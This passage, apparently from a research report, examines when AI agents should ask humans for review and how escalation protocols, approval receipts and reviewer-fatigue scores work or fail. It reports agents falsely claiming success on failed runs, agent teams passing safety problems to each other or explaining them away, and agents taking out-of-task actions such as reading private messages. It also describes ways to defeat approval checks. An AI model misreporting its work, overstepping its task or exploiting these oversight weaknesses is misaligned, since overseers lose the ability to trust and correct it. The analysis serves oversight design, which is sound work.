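Δ is the worse-case loss when the agent picks the safest plan it can without knowing h. If one plan is best either way, Δ is zero and the agent has no need to ask.

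A fact can matter to the business without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking. The true price of maltose changes the recipe, so the agent should ask about it. The basic rule doesn't make this distinction explicit, but L should count only the loss that an answer could prevent.

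Tang and colleagues paired many useful facts with a "twin", a fact of the same form that doesn't change the best plan. For instance, vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but the best plan already returns it by then. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 first.

When given every fact, the four recent models tested produced first plans that were impossible to carry out on 5–28% of tasks. When they had to ask for missing facts, this rose to 58% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, and 98% for GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked fewer than one question per task. The other three models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so their questions were only slightly better aimed than if they had ignored the plan. Asking more questions didn't solve this. On most of the larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and still learned only 37%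 of the facts that mattered.

These results look worse than the HiL-Bench leaderboard partly because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing, though a real dispatcher would probably mention the vehicle that has to be back by ten. The restriction makes sense for measuring how well an agent targets its questions, but a company should let its agents ask the general question too.

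The study also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without supplying the fact that would have corrected it. A standard simulated user left out the fact in only 7% of replies. The participants worked from notes and were not experienced dispatchers, so the exact share may be different for people who do the job. Still, the gap between people and the simulated user suggests that tests with simulated users overestimate how much an agent learns from a refusal. An agent that is told only "no, that won't work" should ask what is wrong before it tries again.

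### How often deployed agents ask

The gaps in benchmark tasks are deliberate. Figures from everyday use are scarcer, and most come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The company trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on the complex ones.

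In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. More questions are useful on complex tasks because other supervision decreases. The Decoder reports that the same research found some form of human oversight in 87% of tool calls for simple tasks sent through Anthropic's programming interface, compared with 67% for complex ones.

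The 16.4% figure doesn't measure good judgement, because it includes questions that Claude could have answered by reading a file and excludes the occasions when it should have asked and didn't. It also doesn't show that Claude is better than its users at spotting trouble, since users have less reason to interrupt an agent that has just stopped to consult them. All the figures come from Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the clarification rates cover only coding. To find out whether Claude asks when it should, Anthropic would have to sample turns in which it did not ask and check how many went wrong as a result.

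When an agent fails to ask a question it should have asked, the harm depends on how far it gets before anyone checks its work. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user instruction led to around ten actions on average and occasionally more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A wrong assumption early in a series of a hundred actions may therefore affect most of them before the user sees any result.

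### Asking too much

If the logistics agent asked the dispatcher about each of 1,000 ordinary parcels, the company would spend €150,000 to avoid expected losses of €10,000. The dispatcher would also have less attention left for the refrigerated load, which would lower r where it matters most.

HiL-Bench accounts for this by scoring an agent on the harmonic mean of the share of gaps it asks about and the share of its questions that address a gap. The harmonic mean stays low if either share is low. For example, an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has shares of 80% and 8%. Their ordinary average is 44%, but their harmonic mean is under 15%.

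Training rewards the agent 0.3 for a relevant question and penalizes it 0.1 for an irrelevant one, so a question has a positive expected reward whenever its chance of being relevant is above 25%. The final reward for finding gaps lowers that threshold further. A programmer at the keyboard may accept three irrelevant questions for each relevant one, but that would be far too many for an oncologist between patients, and a developer training an agent for her would need a larger penalty.

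Making an agent doubt itself more than the evidence warrants is a crude way to get it to ask for review. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches what it doesn't know. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait for the human but also worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of options.

Grouping questions can help. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent sets out everything it intends to do, and the user approves or edits the whole plan at once. Anthropic introduced it because people were starting to tune out repeated requests. Reviewing one plan takes much less effort than handling a dozen separate interruptions. But the review comes before most of the work. At that stage, Opus 4.6 could spot only 11% of the gaps in HiL-Bench's database tasks, so an agent with an approved plan still needs a way to stop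 and ask later.

### Agents that leave the problem to each other

When several agents share a job, each may notice a problem and treat it as someone else's. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a project manager and eight coders), all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. Teams of agents put more weight on saving money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap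 was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Some passed the problem to another agent or explained it away. Srinivasan and colleagues calculated that these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents across the models. The explanation was weaker in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, where the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points.

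One attempted remedy was to instruct coders to take any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. This did not reliably help, because a coder who works on one module and never runs the whole program rarely has a concern to report. Having the agents review each other's work was no more reliable, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file in it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

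The coders' behaviour was not unreasonable in itself, because an agent that keeps to its own module and leaves other people's files alone is respecting its authorised scope. Letting every agent fix anything would bring back the problem of overstepping. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole result avoids that problem, as long as the others can report to it.

Even a diligent safety lead could not have met both sepsis goals. Someone had to decide how to trade missed cases against money, and that choice belongs to the hospital. The teams had no person to ask, so the agents made the choice themselves in the code they wrote. In a real hospital, the safety lead would be the natural agent to stop the work and ask.

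## From pause to answer: what is sent, to whom, and what happens meanwhile

After an agent stops and asks, somebody has to receive the question and answer it while the answer is still useful. The €520 ticket to Lisbon shows how this works under Sato's draft. Suppose the company has since added a rule that the agent may buy a ticket above €400 only if the consultant's manager approves. The airline will hold the last seat for 20 minutes.

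### The hold

When the agent tries to buy the seat, the enforcement point in Sato's draft puts the agent's session into a pending state. The session stays there until a reviewer gives a valid answer, or until time runs out and the system applies an outcome the company chose beforehand. Meanwhile, the enforcement point rejects every change the agent attempts, including changes policy would otherwise permit. The agent may still read the booking and the event log, check how much time is left, and list the actions open to it, so it can plan, for example by working out which flight to propose if the manager doesn't want this one.

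The hold also blocks helpful changes, so the agent has to buy any refundable fallback ticket before asking about the €520 seat.

Sato intends the hold to guarantee that nothing about the booking changes while a person is deciding. But the hold can't stop the airline from selling the seat, which it may do after 20 minutes. Sato's drafts also differ on whether the hold covers other agents in the same system. The escalation draft freezes the whole booking. A companion draft, the Agent Execution Protocol, freezes only the session of the agent that asked, so another agent could move the trip to Friday while the manager is approving a flight for Thursday. The wider freeze prevents this, but it also lets one agent's question block everyone else's work on the booking.

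The companion draft partly makes up for the missing trigger for ordinary refusals. After five refusals in a row (the default), or once the agent has no permitted way to reach its goal or undo its work, the enforcement point stops the agent and notifies a person. That person can set a new goal, start a backup plan, open a full escalation or close the session. The decision about the €520 fare could reach a person this way even without the company's new rule.

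However, under the same companion draft, an agent's own request for review counts only if policy would permit the action. Under the escalation draft, the request pauses the work whatever the policy engine decides, so even an agent that policy has refused could ask for help.

### What the reviewer receives

The enforcement point, not the agent, writes the request and sends it to the first reviewer. It has to include:

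- identifiers for the escalation, the booking, the agent's session and its access token;
- the trigger, with details, and a reference to the recorded reason for the rule if a rule caused the pause;
- a summary of the agent's declaration, covering its goal, type of reasoning, confidence and requested action;
- the current state of the booking and the actions that approval would make available;
- a score for the agent's past conduct and whether the score is rising or falling;
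- the ordered list of reviewers and the time each one has;
- the time of the request and the enforcement point's signature over its contents.

Some triggers require extra information in the request. A budget request has to list the natural stopping points in the work and what each would cost to reach. A request about suspected crime has to summarise the evidence without personal data and give any legal deadline for reporting it.

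For the Lisbon ticket, the manager most needs to know the price and when the airline's hold ends. Sato provides no dedicated field for either. A developer could put them in the trigger details or in an optional field for extra data, but software from another company might not display them.

Sato does not specify the delivery channel, which could be a phone notification, an email, a WhatsApp message or CHEQ, a separate protocol for confirming agents' actions. If the channel reports a delivery failure, the request goes to the next reviewer at once. A delivered but unread email does not count as a failure, so the first reviewer's time keeps running.

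By default, a reviewer who shows no activity for five minutes gets a reminder. After three unanswered reminders, the system must treat her time to answer as used up, even if some remains. This makes little difference to a manager who has 15 minutes, but a surgeon who has two hours could lose most of that time during a single operation. A hospital would therefore need to set a much longer interval between reminders.

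### The answers

| Answer | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The enforcement point checks the action against policy again and lets it run if it passes. | It does not override a refusal by policy. |
| Approve with constraints | The reviewer adds conditions, such as a maximum fare, to the second policy check. | The conditions may expire. |
| Redirect | The reviewer names a different action, which runs if policy permits it. | If policy refuses, the reviewer may answer again. |
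| Terminate | The agent's session ends and its access token stops working. | The reviewer must record a reason, including a safety or risk basis. |
| Defer | The reviewer gets more time. | Each reviewer may defer once, for no longer than the original allowance. |
| Approve with payment | The agent gets a larger budget once the system has verified the payment. | It is available only for the three budget triggers. |

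The list doesn't include a plain refusal. A manager who thinks €520 is too much has to name another action or end the session. To end it, she would have to invent a safety or risk reason, and the agent would stop looking for a cheaper flight. Sato allows a plain refusal only when the system asks a person to clarify a goal or confirm an action that policy already permits, and he notes that its status is still unsettled. A plain refusal should be an ordinary answer, since it is probably the most common response a manager will want to give besides approval.

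### A seat held for 20 minutes

Suppose the company lists two reviewers, the manager and then a travel administrator, and gives each of them 15 minutes.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rule pauses the agent, and the manager receives the request. |
| 5 and 10 | The manager receives reminders and doesn't respond. |
| 15 | Her time runs out. The system has 30 seconds to notify the administrator. |
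| 20 | The airline releases the seat, and another passenger buys it. |
| 22 | The administrator approves. Her answer is valid and policy permits the purchase, but the seat has gone. |

The consultant misses her meeting even though everyone has kept to the rules, because the two reviewers had about 30 minutes between them to decide about something that would last only 20 minutes.

With n reviewers who have t minutes each, half a minute for each handover and s minutes to complete the purchase, a seat held for H minutes is safe only if

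nt + 0.5(n − 1) + s ≤ H

With two reviewers and two minutes set aside to buy the ticket, t can be at most 8.75 minutes. If the company had allowed each reviewer eight minutes, the administrator would have received the request soon after minute 8. She took about seven minutes to answer, so her approval would have come at around minute 15. Sato lets the request set a different time limit for each reviewer, so the booking system could calculate these limits from the airline's hold.

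The company could also ask both people at once and accept whichever answer came first. Under Sato's draft, it asks them one after the other, which spares the second reviewer most requests but uses up time waiting for a first reviewer who may be asleep.

Deferring makes the problem worse. If the manager defers at minute 14 and takes the full extension, her turn lasts until minute 30, and the administrator first hears about the seat ten minutes after the airline has released it. If she doesn't defer, she can probably still save the purchase by answering at minute 17, after her turn has ended, because the draft accepts an answer from anyone on the list while the escalation is pending.

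### What silence should mean

If the administrator hadn't answered either, the system would have had to apply an outcome without a human decision. Sato requires the company to choose that outcome in advance.

Suspending the booking preserves the work so far and is the default when every reviewer has run out of time. It suits an invoice that can wait until Monday. But somebody then has to restart the work by hand, and if nobody is responsible for that, the booking stays unfinished, as it would if the agent had stalled silently.

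Ending the session revokes the agent's authority and applies a closing step that the designer wrote for that kind of object. For example, the step for an unfinished conference booking could release the hotel rooms before the hotel starts charging for them. The refrigerated lorry from the earlier example also needs such a step, because its load keeps getting warmer whether the system suspends or ends the task, unless somebody has specified a cold store where the driver should take it.

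Approving by default keeps the work moving and can cost much less than waiting. Suppose the Lisbon meeting is worth €3,000 to the company and the manager approves four out of five such tickets. If silence counts as refusal, the company loses €2,480 (the value of the meeting minus the fare) in 80% of cases, an average of €1,984. If silence counts as approval, the company wastes the €520 fare in 20% of cases, an average of €104.

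The balance is different for a €50,000 invoice with new bank details. If 2% of such changes are fraudulent, approving the payment when no one replies loses €1,000 on average. If paying a genuine invoice late costs €100, waiting loses €98 on average.

Sato allows silence to count as approval only if the action passes the policy check, the designer has not marked its class as high-value, and no rule has sent the decision to a person. The last condition rules this out for the Lisbon ticket, despite the figures above. This is the right result, because the company can get the same benefit more safely with a rule that lets the agent spend up to €550 when a meeting is less than a day away. A person would then have decided in advance what the agent may buy. If silence gave permission, anyone who had gained control of the agent could get requests approved by sending them at three in the morning, when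 nobody was likely to be awake to refuse them.

The draft permits silence to count as approval for some threshold alerts, but neither permits nor forbids this when the agent has asked for review. A company could therefore configure an agent to go ahead if it says it is unsure and nobody replies. The draft should prohibit this.

Oddly, a company can choose approval as the outcome when one reviewer's time runs out, but not when the whole list of reviewers has been exhausted. A company that did so would approve the action before asking the second reviewer. Sato leaves the responsibilities of a reviewer who never answers to a later document.

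### Tying an approval to one action

Sato's draft uses two signatures to tie the manager's approval to the purchase she saw. The manager signs the escalation's identifier, her own identifier, her decision and the time. The enforcement point signs the request. Anyone who relies on the approval must verify both signatures and check that the request names the same booking and action.

Each escalation also accepts only one final answer. If somebody resends the manager's approval after the system has acted on it, the enforcement point rejects it. In an earlier revision, Sato mistakenly relied on the reviewer's signature to prevent this, but a copied signature is as valid as the original. He has since corrected the error.

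A weakness remains because the four items the reviewer signs do not include any condition attached to the approval. If the manager sets a maximum fare of €520, someone able to alter her message on its way to the enforcement point could change the limit to €5,200, and her signature would still be valid. The request has no dedicated field for the price either, so the two signatures may prove only that she approved buying a ticket for this trip.

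*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another Internet-Draft, makes an approval valid only for the exact payment approved, as Faramesh does. The software first writes the proposed action as a structured record, including parameters such as the amount, currency and payee, and computes a hash of it. The approver then signs a second record containing the hash, the exact version of the policy, a single-use random number and an expiry time.

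In Schrock's example, an agent proposes a transfer of $2.4 million that needs two approvals. The authorisation lasts 15 minutes. An approver signs after about three and a half minutes, and the system commits the transfer 22 seconds later. Committing the transfer uses up the one-time number, as does a refusal or an expiry, so silence can never approve the transfer. The agent can't approve its own proposal, and neither approver can sign twice.

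The approver normally signs with a key that stays on her own phone or security device, so the company running the approval service can't forge her signature. An auditor can verify the resulting receipt without access to that company's systems. In the strongest arrangement, the bank's payment system verifies the approval before it sends money. But a receipt doesn't prove that the approver saw the right figures. If her screen shows $2,400 and the record contains $2,400,000, her signature on the larger amount is still valid. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the protocol and requires the approver's software to build the display from the same data it hashes.

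An agent can also attach one of six reasons for asking: the action is irreversible, the amount is large, the agent is uncertain, the situation is new, the agent lacks authority, or a rule requires approval. Three of these match Sato's three cases. Schrock allows the last reason only when none of the other five fits, and has the agent name the rule separately. For the €800 refund that was both above the agent's limit and reserved for a manager, the manager would learn more from this than from Sato's request, which records only that a rule sent it to her.

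Kumaresan (2026), in *counter-sign*, puts more emphasis on deciding in advance what happens if nobody answers. The agent signs a proposal, called an Intent, that states who may approve it, how many of them must agree, how long they have and what the outcome is if they don't respond. The approvers return signed decisions. In one example, an agent proposes to release a payment to a supplier, and the financial controller has 600 seconds to respond. She doesn't, so the service records a signed rejection and the payment is not sent. An auditor can later distinguish this unanswered request from one that was lost.

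Kumaresan argues that a dishonest approval service could do no worse than delay a request, because the default would stop the action when time ran out. This is true if the default is rejection, as it is in both of Kumaresan's examples. But if a company could set the default to approval, the service could get an action approved by withholding the request until the deadline passed. The draft would be safer if it required the default to be rejection for every high-risk action.

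The payment example also ties approval to action more loosely than Schrock's receipts do. The Intent describes the payment as "release vendor payout" and gives neither the amount nor the payee. A developer could add them, but the draft doesn't list such details among an Intent's minimum contents.

Sato's draft could be combined with either of these protocols. It specifies the order of reviewers and the hold, but leaves weaker proof of what each reviewer approved. Schrock and Kumaresan specify in detail what an approval proves, but not whom to ask next if the first approver is asleep. For the Lisbon ticket, combining Sato's list of reviewers with Schrock's receipt would settle whom to ask next and prove what was approved, as long as the receipt expired no later than the airline's hold.

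### Escalation in the five-plane architecture

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) treats escalation as one of six ways to interrupt an agent. At each of seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result, the system can pause the agent, escalate, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition holds, or roll it back. A reasoning component decides what the agent may do, and four others apply the decision to networks, identities, devices and data.

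Escalate suspends the agent, saves its position and sends the decision to a higher authority, which can reply with any of the six operations. For example, a manager could change the Lisbon ticket to a cheaper fare class, or allow the purchase but remove the agent's permission to book a hotel. This is more flexible than Sato's list of answers. But none of the six operations gives the agent more authority than it had, so a manager who wants to raise the €400 limit would have to do so elsewhere.

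The higher authority can also be another agent or an automated workflow, so Escalate doesn't guarantee human review. An automated recipient may be fine for a technical check, but a company that reserves a decision for a person would have to specify that the recipient is a person.

Tallam gives Pause an optional time limit and Defer a deadline, but sets no time limit for Escalate. The Lisbon request could therefore remain open long after the seat was no longer available. A developer would have to add a deadline and an outcome, the parts Sato specifies most fully.

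Tallam is more careful about what the system must save before an action runs: the details of the call, a checkpoint to return to, and a token that marks repeated attempts as the same action. The token would help with an ambiguity in Sato's draft. In one passage, the enforcement point carries out an approved action as soon as policy permits. In another, the agent may resubmit the action after approval. A system that did both might buy the consultant two tickets, unless the airline recognised the token and treated the second purchase as a repeat of the first.

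### Floods, cancellations and other organisations

Because each escalation freezes the booking, a faulty or hijacked agent can block it by repeatedly asking for review. Sato requires a limit on how often an agent may ask but doesn't set a number. For departures from a declared plan, the limit is five escalations in ten minutes, after which the system combines the rest into one review. Too many requests can also wear out the reviewer, and the draft has a separate rule for that.

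A further rule stops an agent from repeating a question after a person has refused to clarify its goal. The new description of the goal must differ from every earlier one by at least 30% of its text, unless the company uses a classifier that compares meanings. Counting changed characters is a poor test. If an agent corrected a dose from 100 mg to 10 mg, the system would reject the correction as a repeat because only one character had changed, yet it would accept the original request padded with extra words. Comparing the proposed actions would be better.

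The reason for an action can also disappear during the wait. Suppose the client cancels the Lisbon meeting at minute 10 and the company marks the whole task as abandoned. The enforcement point then ends the agent's session, withdraws the request and tells the manager she no longer needs to answer, so that she doesn't approve a useless ticket at minute 12.

The same rule works less well for the cancelled conference. If the booking agent has no question pending, then under the draft, a person is asked how to close the work down. If it does have one pending, the session ends automatically, and only the closing step written in advance determines what happens to the hotel rooms. The session also ends if the company has merely suspended the conference for a day. A person should decide in both situations.

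Sato leaves open how escalations should work between organisations. Suppose a manufacturer requires its safety officer to release every shipment of lithium batteries, and its agent hands the job to a carrier's agent. The draft does not specify whether the carrier's system must follow the manufacturer's rule if the carrier has no such rule. It also does not specify how a pause in one company's system reaches the other, or how the carrier would verify that the safety officer had approved the shipment.

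A receipt like Schrock's could answer the last question, because the carrier could verify it without access to the manufacturer's records. The carrier would still have to trust the manufacturer's list of approvers. The receipt would not settle whose rules apply, so the two companies would need to agree on that in their contract.

### Implementations and tests

Version -05 of Sato's draft replaced its core (the request format, the answers, the hold and the time limits) with notes referring to the version Sato posted on 10 June 2026. A developer working from -05 alone could not have built the mechanism. The next revision restored the text and corrected several errors, including a count of five answers where the draft defined six.

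Sato mentions a reference implementation of the escalation mechanism in passing but reports no results from it. The companion draft follows a booking agent through one complete step, but policy permits the action without anyone's approval.

The other proposals come with more evidence, although little of it concerns waiting for people. Software has checked that, in Schrock's mathematical models, no approval can be used twice and no agent can approve itself. Three programs for verifying receipts, each in a different programming language, agree on a shared set of test cases, but Schrock does not count them as independent implementations because they come from a single code repository. A separate group, COSA, announced an independent implementation in July. Kumaresan publishes working code and test cases, including some with forged approvals. Tallam measured policy decisions at a few microseconds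 each, but left testing the full system with live agents to future work.

None of these tests measures how often a person answers before the seat is gone. A company that adopted Sato's draft could find out from its event log, which must include the time of every notification, answer and timeout.

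## Whether the reviewer can judge

An answer that arrives in time can still be wrong. To judge the request for the €520 ticket to Lisbon, the consultant's manager needs evidence such as the time of the meeting and the cheaper flights the agent ruled out. She also needs a few minutes to read it, enough knowledge of the trip to decide whether the meeting justifies the fare, and the authority to refuse. Her answer is useful only if the agent hasn't bought the ticket yet.

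*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds willingness to this list, and willingness depends partly on how responsible the person feels. A manager who expects to be blamed for a missed meeting, but not for spending €120 unnecessarily, has a reason to approve the fare regardless of what she thinks of it.

Public descriptions of agents contain little information about these conditions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, audited 63 research papers and technical or policy documents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how the agent used tools and 37 clearly showed what monitoring records it left, but only 6 clearly showed where a person or policy could stop an action. Some companies may have controls they don't publish, but Shi and DiFranzo chose unusually detailed documents, so a typical document probably reveals even less.

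### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and escalate 3% of them. Reviewing 300 requests at four minutes each takes 20 hours, or roughly a full day's work for three people. If 2% of the proposals are bad, the reviewers receive six bad ones and 294 good ones. If they catch half of the bad ones, the other three go through.

Each reviewer sees about 100 requests a day, of which only two are wrong. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output instead of checking it. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up, makes the problem worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people in this position may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. But a high approval rate doesn't prove this has happened, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of these requests.

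Escalating more actions can reduce the number of errors that reviewers stop. The table assumes the company has 20 hours of review time a day and escalates the riskiest actions first. The error counts and catch rates are invented to show the effect.

| Share escalated | Requests | Minutes for each | Wrong requests | Share caught | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 40 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
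| 1.5% | 150 | 8 | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 3% | 300 | 4 | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 6% | 600 | 2 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |

Sending reviewers 600 requests a day instead of 300 gives them one more error to catch but halves the time they have for each request. The company could hire more people to keep the time at four minutes per request, but it would then pay for another 20 hours of work a day to stop, on average, half an error more.

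*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows the same pattern for agents, with safety highest when they escalate less than everything. The earlier rule for when an agent should ask must therefore count the later errors that a tired reviewer misses among the drawbacks of asking.

### Experiments on people supervising agents

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve participants' ability to correct such actions nearly as much. Interviews and comments suggested that people intervened when they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. A request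 from the agent that points out exactly what is doubtful might help them recognise such moments, whereas a pause button does not.

Even an explicit request often isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

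| How permission worked | Participants | Requests per person | Out-of-task actions approved when asked | Out-of-task actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person decided every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The person set four rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent referred most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved 133 of the 148 out-of-task actions that went ahead. Perhaps having set rules made them feel that the agent was already under control, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment.

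Some of these approvals were reasonable. All 31 rule-setters who were asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and a user is entitled to extend an agent's task. It is harder to explain why 17 of 23 let it read private messages.

In this experiment, people who received ten requests approved slightly more out-of-task actions than those who received 18, so fatigue was probably not the main problem. However, a session of about 11 minutes can't show how a reviewer performs after six hours.

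More time and effort don't guarantee good judgement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and participants knew those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

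In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond what was required, but their extra checks often could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise it.

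Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the code after they found the defect.

Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this needs a larger test. If it holds, the company's reviewers may not stay alert, because they see an average of 49 good requests between errors. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less involved as their confidence in an agent grew.

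The agent's own report can mislead a careful reviewer too. *CURA* (2026) tested agents operating a computer and found that they claimed success in 64 of 71 failed runs and declared failure in none. A reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's report, such as the airline's record of a booking.

### Oversight in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research organisation Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test whether coding agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks in ways scientists would accept. They argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can observe its work and can control it. They found that developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and observation a person needs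 to use them well.

The first of the three practices examined is auditing after the work is done. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. Only a review of the agent's steps revealed the mistake.

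Auditing can take far longer than the four minutes in the load calculation. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about US presidents' birthplaces. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. Better displays can help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new design for showing an agent's actions cut the time people needed to find errors.

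Monitoring happens while the agent works. In another task, the agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. It also misses some errors. Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB at one, so moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

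Steering happens before the agent starts, when a user can limit which files it may open, set a budget or break the job into smaller steps. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), 17 experienced developers described similar preventive work. Steering leaves fewer decisions to review later, but the user has to anticipate what might go wrong.

Evidence from a single laboratory can't show how common these failures are. The failures were also easier to recover from there, because the researchers could run a task again, which an oncologist can't do with a course of chemotherapy.

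### The Sato draft's readiness score

The September version of Sato's draft tries to detect when a reviewer is no longer paying attention. Before accepting an approval, the enforcement point calculates a readiness score from 0 to 1, which the reviewer never sees. It is a weighted average of five components:

| Component | Default weight | Scores zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.25 | The reviewer answers in less than three seconds |
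| Variety of decisions | 0.20 | The last ten decisions are identical |
| Written reasons | 0.20 | The reviewer gives none of the reasons the system recommends |
| Length of session | 0.20 | The session exceeds the company's limit |
| Emotional state | 0.15 | Response times vary widely, written reasons sound negative and the reviewer reports a problem |

The system forces the reviewer to rest if the score falls below 0.40 and at least one of three other signs is present: three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, a drop of more than 60% in response time over five approvals, or written reasons for fewer than a tenth of the approvals where the system recommends giving them. The reviewer then can't approve anything for 30 minutes by default, though a company can set the rest anywhere from ten minutes to 24 hours.

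In Sato's example, a procurement agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the reviewer's response time falls from 45 seconds to under three. If she also gives no reasons and approves everything, she scores zero on the first three components. Early in a long session, with no emotional warning signs, her total score is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, and the rest period begins.

But the score is easy to defeat. If she pastes the same sentence into every reason field, her score rises to 0.55, which is too high to trigger either a rest or a warning. A reviewer who approves everything in four seconds from the start also avoids the rest. The system compares her response time with her usual speed, so she gets full marks for response time. Even with no written reasons and a session over the limit, she scores 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and the rest requires a score below 0.40.

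The score can also penalise good work. If 2% of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer has an 82% chance of approving all of the next ten, and so scoring zero for variety. Suppose she used to take 45 seconds per request and now recognises routine purchases in eight seconds. If she gives no written reasons, her score is about 0.38, and three quick approvals trigger the rest.

Sato says the default thresholds are calibrated for general enterprise use but gives no data, and his reference list contains no study of fatigue. The experiments above give little support to the ten-second sign. Yan's participants who decided on every action averaged about eight seconds per action, yet blocked about 60% of the out-of-task actions. The programmers who missed hidden defects had spent nearly six minutes on the task. Ten seconds may be ample for reviewing a lounge pass and far too little for reviewing code,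 so a company would need different limits for different decisions.

No evidence supports the 30-minute rest either. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it doesn't give her better evidence, and she may trust the agent just as much when she returns.

The drawback of a rest is easier to see when a decision is urgent. The airline holds the Lisbon seat for 20 minutes, so a 30-minute rest would outlast the hold, and even the minimum rest would use up half of it. Sato requires a second reviewer who can take over, which helps if that person is available. In the load calculation, each half-hour rest would pass seven or eight requests to colleagues who may be getting tired themselves. The rule also blocks approvals but doesn't mention redirection, so a reviewer barred from approving a purchase because of fatigue could apparently still redirect the agent to a different one.

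Sato adds an exception because an attacker could trigger a rest by flooding the reviewer with requests. If more than 40% of the requests that lowered the reviewer's score came from one agent session in the last 15 minutes, the system raises an alert and does not enforce the rest. But in Sato's procurement example, a single agent sends all 47 requests. If it did so in one session, the exception would cancel the rest the example describes, and the reviewer could go on approving purchases in under three seconds. Holding that agent's requests and sending other urgent ones to the second reviewer would be better.

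### Comparing the remedies

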